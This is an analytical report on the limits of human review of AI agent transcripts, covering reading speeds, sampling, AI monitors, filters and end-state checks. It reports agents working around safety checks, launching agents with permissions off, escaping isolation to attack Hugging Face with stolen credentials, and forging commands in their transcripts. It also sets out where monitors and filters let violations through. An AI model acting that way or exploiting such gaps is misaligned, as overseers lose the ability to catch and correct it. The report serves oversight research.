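Zhang and colleagues report a faster pace for a narrower task. Before building HANSEL, two researchers went through 96 web-agent runs and marked each step that someone would need to see to verify the answer. This took the pair about 20 hours, or 12.5 minutes per run, even though the runs averaged only 12 steps. They marked a quarter of the steps.

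Careful labellers also disagree with each other. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had at least two people label each of 106 web-agent sessions. The labellers disagreed about whether the agent had achieved the user's goal in 22 of them, which is 79% agreement. Two people who guessed would also agree quite often, so researchers correct for this with a measure called Cohen's *κ* (kappa):

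*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A *κ* of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here it was 0.57, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. Labellers disagreed in 29 sessions about whether the agent had gone about the task properly, whatever the result (*κ* = 0.45). The two researchers who marked steps for HANSEL agreed much better (*κ* = 0.80), perhaps because their question was more precise. When two trained people disagree about one session in five, a company can't be certain which sessions contain a failure, so it can't measure its reviewers' hit rate very exactly.

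Rosset and colleagues then showed the labellers the verdict and reasoning of an AI system that had judged the same sessions. The labellers changed 34 of their judgements about the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. One labeller admitted to having given too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct, which is the same mistake that participants made with the flowchart. In one of these runs, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters but then chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the list.

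Some labellers may have deferred to the AI, and they still disagreed with each other about 18 sessions afterwards. But there is other evidence that labellers are too generous. An expert re-examined 30 sessions that human labellers had marked as successes in an earlier dataset, and judged 8 to be failures under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines.

### Was the evidence there to see?

Reviewers can't be blamed for missing an error that left no trace in the record, but most failed runs do seem to leave one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run reached its final failure.

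Agents acted on the contradicting evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, an agent had received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and in 32 runs the contradicting evidence was already there at that point.

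A person reading these 68 records could in principle have caught the error before the end. In the other 27, a reviewer might still have noticed an unsupported claim, but would have had to look outside the record to show it was wrong.

The 72% is a much less certain guide to what people would notice. An AI model, Claude, did the annotating, and no human checked its judgements about the evidence. The annotation also took it as given that every run had failed, and a contradiction is far easier to find in a run known to have failed than among a hundred runs that are mostly fine.

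### What the studies leave unmeasured

No published experiment seems to have measured how many violations people miss when they review agent sessions at different speeds. In the studies above, people worked at their own pace or within about five minutes, and nobody set a playback speed. Any figure for how many violations a reviewer would miss at 2x is therefore inferred from other kinds of material.

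The studies also concern mistakes more than deliberate rule-breaking. An agent that estimates a price or forgets refunds isn't trying to hide anything. The closest category to rule-breaking is in Lù and colleagues' dataset, and it covers recordings in which the agent achieves the goal but also does something harmful, such as posting to a channel that the whole company reads. Lù and colleagues used these recordings to test AI models and give no miss rate for people. An agent that knowingly broke a rule might be harder to catch, because it could write a plausible account of its work and reviewers already trust plausible accounts. It might also be easier to catch if the action itself were strange enough.

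The tasks were short, and errors were common. In the experiments on finished runs, at least half of the answers were wrong, and participants knew their job was to judge them. Because people miss targets more often when they are rare, reviewers who see one violation in a hundred sessions would probably do worse than these participants.

Most of the studies were also too small to detect anything but a large effect. Researchers would need nearly 400 violations at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 50% to 40% at a higher speed. The largest of these experiments had 71 hidden defects in total.

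## How much of a long agent run can one person check?

A reviewer can miss a violation by running out of time before reaching it or by reading past it without noticing. For a very long run, lack of time usually causes more of the misses, so an estimate has to start with how long the record takes to read.

### Hours of reading

For a written transcript,

review time = tokens × words per token / words read per minute.

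A transcript of a million tokens contains 750,000 words, at three quarters of a word per token. Reading it once takes about 52 hours at 238 words per minute, Brysbaert's average for non-fiction. It takes about 45 hours at 275 words per minute, the rate above which comprehension of speech falls faster. Both times are longer than a working week, even without breaks or rereading the instruction.

The transcript's contents can change the estimate far more than the choice between those two rates. Code that needs proper checking takes much longer to review. If a line of code averages ten tokens, a million tokens make 100,000 lines, which take 500 hours at the 200 lines an hour recommended for code review. A reviewer can pass over thousands of tokens of repeated or blank text in seconds. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4o in 2024, some agents repeated an action until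 they ran out of tokens and others filled their output with blank space. But METR notes that the repeated actions were sometimes slightly modified, and a reviewer who skips the whole loop will miss those changes.

The table shows an invented mix for a million-token transcript, again with ten tokens to a line of code.

| Part of the transcript | Tokens | Hours if the reviewer reads code like prose | Hours if the reviewer checks the code |
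|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's commentary | 300,000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Code | 200,000 | 10.5 | 100 |
| Logs with new content | 50,000 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Repeated logs, skipped | 450,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29 | 118 |

The 52-hour estimate could be nearly twice the real figure or less than half of it, depending mostly on whether the reviewer needs to know what the code does.

### How long sessions are

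Most sessions are much shorter than a million tokens. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session has about four turns, each consisting of a user's prompt and the work that follows. In an average turn, the agent takes around 10 actions and writes 2,400 words. Four turns therefore contain 9,600 words, which take 40 minutes to read. The two researchers who marked up web-agent runs for HANSEL needed about a minute per step, and at that pace 40 actions would also take about 40 minutes. A full transcript would take longer because it also includes the files the agent opened and the output of its commands.

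People who know their subject well give reviewers more to read. In sessions that Anthropic's classifier rated as expert, each prompt typically led to 3,200 words of output, compared with about 600 in novice sessions. At those rates, four prompts produce 54 minutes of reading in an expert session and 10 minutes in a novice one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median turn of about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes in early January 2026. A few months earlier, that threshold was under 25 minutes.

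People also run several agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the company's heaviest users (the 99th percentile) regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent turns a day. To watch all of that in an eight-hour day, someone would have to play it at more than 7.5 times normal speed. The load was lighter across OpenAI's whole research organisation, at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Watching all of it at normal speed would take about three full-time watchers for every researcher. A written record might take less time to review, because agents spend some of those hours waiting for programs to finish.

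### Choosing a speed when time is short

A reviewer who can't finish a transcript has to choose between reading part of it carefully and covering more of it quickly. If a violation is equally likely to be anywhere in the record, the expected share caught is coverage times hit rate, as before, but both now depend on the reading speed. For a written transcript,

coverage = words read per minute × minutes available / words in the record, but never more than 1.

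When coverage is below 1, the share of violations caught depends only on the reading rate multiplied by the hit rate at that rate, because the time available and the length of the record are fixed. The best speed is the one that maximizes this product.

Suppose a reviewer goes through a 100,000-word transcript once. The hit rates in the table are invented, because nobody has measured them for transcripts. At the higher speeds, they also account for violations the reviewer misses by skipping over text.

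| Words per minute | Hit rate | Rate × hit rate | Caught in 2 hours | Caught in 7 hours | Caught in 14 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 65% | 78 | 9% | 33% | 65% |
| 238 | 50% | 119 | 14% | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 36% | 144 | 17% | 36% | 36% |
| 600 | 20% | 120 | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| 800 | 10% | 80 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With two hours, the reviewer does best at 400 words per minute. They miss 64% of the violations on the pages they cover, compared with 50% at 238 words per minute, but they cover 48% of the transcript instead of 29% and catch slightly more in total. With seven hours, they can read everything at 238, and going faster only lowers the hit rate. With fourteen hours, they do better by slowing down to 120. In general, the best speed is either the one that maximises reading speed × hit rate or the one that just gets through the whole record in time, whichever is slower.

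In this example, skimming at 400 words per minute finds more violations per hour than reading at 238, but only if the hit rate stays above about 30%. An error rate curve slightly steeper than the invented one would reverse the result. Duggan and Payne's students did about equally well on minor details whether they skimmed a whole article or read half of it, which suggests that speed multiplied by hit rate changes little over this range. However, their test measured memory for statements, not the ability to notice a violation. The best speed is probably far lower for code than for prose, because code takes much longer to check.

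A fast first pass is reasonable when the reviewer only needs to find one violation to raise the alarm. If a transcript contains five violations and the reviewer has a 17% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 61%, provided the chances are independent. But a fast pass is a poor basis for declaring any particular page clean, because a reviewer with those odds would miss a violation on that page 83% of the time.

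### Checking a random sample of sessions

A company with thousands of sessions might instead read a few of them properly. If a share *p* of sessions contain a violation and a reviewer checks *n* sessions at random,

chance that the sample contains a violation = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the reviewer notices the violation in a bad session with probability *h*,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p* × *h*)ⁿ.

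If 1% of sessions contain violations, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one. If reviewers notice only half of the violations they read, which is close to the rate in several of the error-detection studies, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 22%. The table repeats this calculation for larger samples, assuming each session takes 40 minutes to read.

| Sessions checked | Reading time | Sample contains a violation | Reviewer catches one |
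|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 hours | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 67 hours | 63.4% | 39.4% |
| 300 | 202 hours | 95.1% | 77.8% |
| 600 | 403 hours | 99.8% | 95.1% |

A reviewer who notices half of the violations needs to check about twice as many sessions as one who notices them all to have the same chance of catching one. Finding no violations is also weak evidence that agents are behaving well. If this reviewer checks 50 sessions and finds none, nearly 12% of all sessions could still contain violations, at 95% confidence.

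Some serious violations are much rarer than 1%. Anthropic's assessment of the model Mythos 5.1 describes internal monitoring that caught the model working around safety checks and, very rarely, launching other agents with permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A session with 40 actions might contain about 40 completions, which are single responses from the model. If no two incidents fell in the same session, up to 0.4% of such sessions would contain one. A reviewer with a 50% hit rate who checked 50 sessions would then have less than a 10% chance of catching any. The true share of sessions could be lower if incidents cluster, or higher if the monitoring missed some.

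### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outsiders, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to reconstruct what the agents had done and why. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens.

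Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person would need about 68,000 hours to read them once, or 34 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Three people reading eight hours a day for the six days would have 144 hours between them, enough to read fewer than three transcripts, or 0.2% of the text. Skimming at 600 words per minute would raise that to 0.5%, so no plausible reading speed would have made much difference.

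The agents' messages were a smaller body of text, but reading them all would still have taken nearly all of the time the three investigators had. The message board's files contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of larger files, which the investigators reduced to about 70,000 messages and files. About 63,000 of these were ordinary messages, which would take 132 hours to read at an assumed 30 words each. They were also hard to follow because agents wrote them as long strings of capitals and abbreviations. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name.

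They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed them to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, while a person reading 238 words a minute gets through about 317 tokens. But the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At that reading speed, a thousand pages of 500 words each take 35 hours, about a quarter of the three people's combined time. Checking the analysis against the transcripts takes even longer. METR reports that the investigators tried to spot-check it but had to defer substantially to the agents.

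The agents' mistakes show why this was a real loss. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one incident, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-looking description. The AI agent that summarised the incident didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI agent review it, and the second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

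Some of the evidence was also missing or false. METR estimates that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents ran hidden commands in place of some of the ones they appeared to run. The replacements METR found were small and obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts, but an automated search missed several known cases. A reviewer can't catch a violation if its only trace is in the missing or forged part, so the expected share caught also has to be multiplied by the share of violations that left a trace in the record.

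Random samples helped the investigators answer questions about common behaviour. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. In another sample, 9 of 30 agents had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. Because that sample is small, the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but the sample is enough to show that the coordinator's influence was widespread.

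Samples are much less useful for finding a single important event. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board, which helped start the attack. A random sample of 50 of the 1,300 transcripts has only a 4% chance of including that agent's transcript, but it would almost certainly include at least one of the 96 with forged commands. METR's account is therefore more reliable about the main course of events than about whether an agent did something subtle that nobody noticed. METR says it can't rule out more sophisticated forgery.

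In METR's 2024 test of GPT-4o, trained annotators went through 152 failed runs by hand and identified the most important mistake in each. METR classed 68 of these mistakes as real limits of the model's ability, 78 as easy to fix in a general way, and 6 as fixable only with changes tailored to the task. The annotators had an easier job than someone looking for violations, because they knew every run had failed. METR believes a person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors in 2026, but it considers a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time available.

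### How much agent activity people review

Nobody seems to have published the share of all agent activity that people check for violations. Companies have published figures on how often people approve, interrupt or correct agents. These figures show how closely people supervise agents, but not how carefully they read the sessions.

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still watch and step in when something goes wrong. But they can only interrupt for problems they notice, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing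 technical context or corrections, not to stop a violation.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude judged involvement from the context of each action, so these figures leave out any review that happened elsewhere. They also count someone who approves an action without reading it as involved. In OpenAI's data, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. But an intervention to get a program working doesn't mean anyone checked what else the agent had done.

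OpenAI relies mainly on automated monitoring to check its own staff's coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the system covers more than 99.9% of this traffic and that people see only the interactions that look problematic. In roughly its first five months, the system checked tens of millions of sessions and escalated about 1,000 to people, fewer than one in 10,000, for moderately serious concerns. Many of these were deliberate tests. At 40 minutes per session, one person would need about 17 working weeks to read 1,000 sessions and more than 3,000 years to read ten million. By October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before any human response.

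## Can tools get around the reviewer's speed limit?

OpenAI's staff can oversee tens of millions of sessions only because software selects the thousand or so that they read. Other tools vary the playback speed, summarise the recording, or skip it and inspect what the agent left behind. All of these tools save time by showing the reviewer less of the session, so they are safe only if the part left out contains no violations.

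### Slowing down where errors are likely

Speech recognition software gives each result a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the result is to be correct. Nowrin and Vertanen used this score to control playback speed. Each of their 48 participants read 40 short sentences aloud, ten in each of four conditions, and heard the software's version of each sentence once.

| Playback | Correctly judged whether there was an error | Time per sentence |
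|---|---|---|
| Everything at 200 words per minute | 80% | 4.5 s |
| Everything at 140 | 76% | 5.4 s |
| 140 when the score was low, otherwise 200 | 85% | 4.9 s |
| 200, with a beep first when the score was low | 79% | 5.4 s |

The paper's headline figure, a 12% relative improvement, compares selective slowing (85%) with slowing everything (76%). A reviewer is more likely to be choosing between selective slowing and normal speed. Selective slowing scored five percentage points higher than normal speed and took 7% more time, but the gain could be chance (p = 0.1). Listeners did no better with the beep than at normal speed, even though it gave the same warning as the slower speech, so the gain, if real, probably came from the extra listening time rather than the warning.

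Nowrin and Vertanen chose the cut-off for a low score using a pilot with 12 people, in which it flagged 85% of the faulty sentences and 25% of the correct ones. The other 15% of faulty sentences would have played at full speed. Listeners might miss more of these than they would without the tool if they come to treat full speed as a sign that a sentence is correct. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

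A wrong signal does more damage in a screen recording, where a player might run the idle parts at 60x. The simplest adaptive player compares each frame with the one before and speeds up when few pixels change. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a checkbox 20 pixels square covers 0.02% of the picture, while a spinning loading symbol 40 pixels across covers four times as much. If the threshold is high enough for the player to speed through the spinner, it will also speed through the ticking of the checkbox. At 60x, the payment page in the train booking would be visible for a thirtieth of a second. A moving advertisement would keep playback slow unnecessarily.

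A better player could slow down around each click or command in the agent's log. It would show the payment page at a readable speed, but it would play too quickly through a warning that appeared and vanished while the agent was waiting. The fishery reviewers who missed a turtle and a dolphin made the same kind of mistake when they manually skipped ahead because the reel had stopped. If playback slows for 85% of violations and the rest go by too fast to see, even a perfect reviewer can't catch more than 85%.

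### Searching and summarising transcripts

Some questions about a set of transcripts can be answered without reading them. The UK AI Security Institute counted the tool calls in its 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had used the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Most of those submissions were refusals.

For less exact questions, the institute used another language model, GPT-4.1. The model read one message at a time and checked whether it contained a given statement, such as "Please provide extra information", or an equivalent. Asking about whole transcripts gave less reliable results. Putting one question to 90 long transcripts cost about £30, so covering all 6,390 would cost at most about £2,100. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 words, a person would need roughly 4,500 hours to read them all.

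This method works well for finding a particular statement but poorly for finding violations. A violation is usually a mismatch between an instruction and an action hundreds of messages later, and a model that sees one message at a time can't compare the two. The scans also covered only the agents' commentary, not their commands. In the train booking, the scans would have included the agent's promise to protect the card details but not `save_card=true`.

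The institute's own results show that a scan can mislead. The scans found almost nothing in one developer's newest model, which left most of its commentary messages empty. Keyword searches, however, found a stock refusal in 10% of that model's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. The results are compatible because the scans covered fewer transcripts and measured the share of messages affected. But someone who saw only the scan results would have missed the refusals and warnings. The institute spot-checked the scans but gives no error rate for them.

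A reviewer who reads a summary may never see the original text. Software usually summarises a very long transcript in layers, first condensing each part and then condensing the summaries. If a detail has an 80% chance of being kept at each layer, it has a 51% chance of being kept through three. The details most likely to be lost are probably those that look routine, which may include violations.

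A summary can also repeat the agent's own mistakes about what it did. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) estimated that 10% of the time, an agent's reasoning was wrong about why it had done something. METR's investigators found omissions and made-up details in the AI-written analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Nobody seems to have published how often AI summaries of agent sessions leave out a violation.

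### AI monitors that flag sessions for people

A *monitor* is an AI model that reads transcripts and flags the suspicious ones. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a week and 100 of them contain a violation. A monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 90 of the 100, along with about 1,000 harmless sessions. Reading all the flagged sessions at 40 minutes each would take about 730 hours, compared with 667,000 hours for the full million. About one flagged session in 12 would contain a violation, instead of one in 10,000. Reviewers would therefore also be less likely to miss the violations they read, because people miss violations more often when they are rare.

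This is a strong argument for monitors, but it depends on people having time to read the flags:

reviewers needed = flags per day × minutes per flag / minutes each reviewer works per day.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises companies to choose a flagging threshold and work out how many cases it will send to human reviewers, because a percentage alone isn't a policy.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the figures that Anthropic has published about its internal agents. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or 20,000 per working day. People read about 50 a week, or 10 per working day. The table shows how many reviewers each workload requires, assuming eight-hour days.

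| Minutes per flag | Reviewers needed to read every flag | Reviewers needed to read 10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 417 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 1,667 | 0.8 |

Even at two minutes per flag, reading every flag would take 83 people. Anthropic therefore uses more software to filter and summarise the flags, and people read about one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at the current pace would take years. They acknowledge that the pace could rise in an emergency. At ten minutes per flag, ten people could read 5,000 in about two weeks.

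Filters can discard violations that the monitor caught. In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic describes a filter that removes 95% of a monitor's flags. The monitor had flagged two incidents in which the model Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs running on shared computers. Both violated what the user wanted, but neither reached a person through this system. Anthropic thinks the likely reason is that the filter targets more dangerous behaviour.

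The share of violations that people finally catch is a product of several rates:

overall hit rate = share of activity monitored × monitor's hit rate × share kept by the filters × reviewer's hit rate.

If these were 95%, 90%, 80% and 50%, people would catch 34% of the violations. Outsiders can't do this calculation for any real company. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), the product of a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish enough to judge how well their systems work as a whole, and it identifies no other company that has published anything on the subject. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted examples of bad behaviour, but not how often those examples reach a person. The closest figure in the April report comes from a small test of one filter, which let through four of five planted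 transcripts. With only five transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that they hadn't. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. It recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of planted violations that reach people, the share of those that people escalate, and how long detection takes. It also recommends making the planted violations realistic.

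The reviewers' own hit rate is the least known of these numbers. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read the flags at any company, and outside inspections haven't tested them so far either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a METR pilot in which outsiders examined a company's monitoring from the inside. The pilot covered most questions about the monitors' coverage and accuracy, and *Embedded Assessments* suggests that future ones also examine what happens to the flags.

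### Checking the result instead of the record

In the backup example, a reviewer had to spot one wrong digit forty pages into a transcript. Listing the folder's contents would have revealed the mistake in seconds, because the 13 November backup would still be there and the 18 November one would be gone.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. After an agent finishes, the software explores the machine to find where the relevant programs store their data. It then turns the instruction into a list of requirements and tests each one by looking at the screen or reading files and databases. It doesn't count the agent's own claim to have finished as evidence. It can confirm a requirement from one reading of stored data but needs two separate checks to reject one. If the evidence is insufficient, it gives no verdict.

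Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with an AI model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot.

| Tasks | Failed runs accepted by the screenshot model | Failed runs accepted by VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps | 15% | 8% | 18% |
| Desktop programs | 28% | 14% | 22% |
| Scientific software | 25% | 5% | 30% |

The 14% for desktop programs is probably too high. About 18 of the 28 runs behind it had succeeded, but the benchmark's official checker had marked them as failures. Without those, the figure would be around 5%. In runs where the agent wrongly reported success, VeriCUA rejected the claim about 80% of the time. In one such run, the user had asked for one video and the agent had recorded three, which VeriCUA detected by reading the phone's media storage.

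The software takes about 100 seconds to check a run on the Android tasks, and it needs no human time unless it leaves the run undecided. Out of 1,000 desktop sessions, it would leave 220 undecided. If people had to read those at 40 minutes each, they would need about 147 hours, compared with 667 hours to read all 1,000.

These figures measure whether the agent completed its task, not whether it broke a rule on the way. One of VeriCUA's prompts for drawing up requirements includes the line "if the end-state is right, the route does not matter". That is reasonable for judging completion, but some violations occur only in the steps the agent takes to get there.

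| Violation | What a check of the end state would find |
|---|---|
| Deletes the wrong backup | The wrong file is missing |
| Lets a website store card details | The saved card, if the checker can open the customer's account |
| Deletes an unrelated folder | Nothing, unless the checker compares the whole machine with an earlier copy |
| Reads private messages it had no reason to open | Usually nothing |
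| Turns off a security check and later turns it back on | The correct setting |
| Buys the right ticket without asking for approval first | The right ticket |
| Sends a customer list to an outside server | The original list, unchanged |

Some of the most serious violations, such as copying confidential data, leave no trace in the end state. System logs may still show some of them, but then someone has to review the logs. End-state checks are therefore good for finding botched work but a poor way to find out whether an agent stayed within its permissions. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched agents at work and mostly reviewed the output afterwards, so many developers may already be relying too much on these checks.

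### Checking the tools

If people read only what matters and leave the rest to software, someone still has to check the software, and that person reads no faster than before. Monitors may also have the same blind spots as the agents they oversee, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Reviewers may not notice when a tool isn't helping them, since the redesigned displays in earlier studies made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers.

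Whether the objection holds depends on how people check the tool. Reading the sessions a monitor didn't flag is impractical when violations are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged sessions contains a violation, a reviewer who catches half of violations would have to read about 60,000 sessions and find none. At 40 minutes per session, that would take 20 working years.

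Testing with planted violations takes far less work. If a monitor flags about 90% of them, 140 planted sessions are enough to estimate its hit rate to within five percentage points, and nobody has to read those sessions to score the test. If a human reviewer catches about 50%, estimating that rate to within ten points takes about 96 planted sessions, or 64 hours of review. Neither test needs more sessions as agent activity grows. Pistillo and colleagues propose tests of this kind and point out that American airports already project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. They caution that people may behave differently when they suspect a test. Companies would also have to repeat the tests because they keep changing their monitoring systems.

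So the human reading limit doesn't prevent a company from testing its tools on violations it knows how to plant. It does restrict the search for violations nobody has thought of. People may discover these only by reading, as the UK AI Security Institute's staff did with refusals. Reading 50 random sessions a week takes about 33 hours and covers 2,600 sessions a year. A reviewer who catches half of the violations in those sessions has about a 73% chance of discovering a new kind of violation within the year if it occurs in one session in 1,000, and about a 12% chance if it occurs in one in 10,000.
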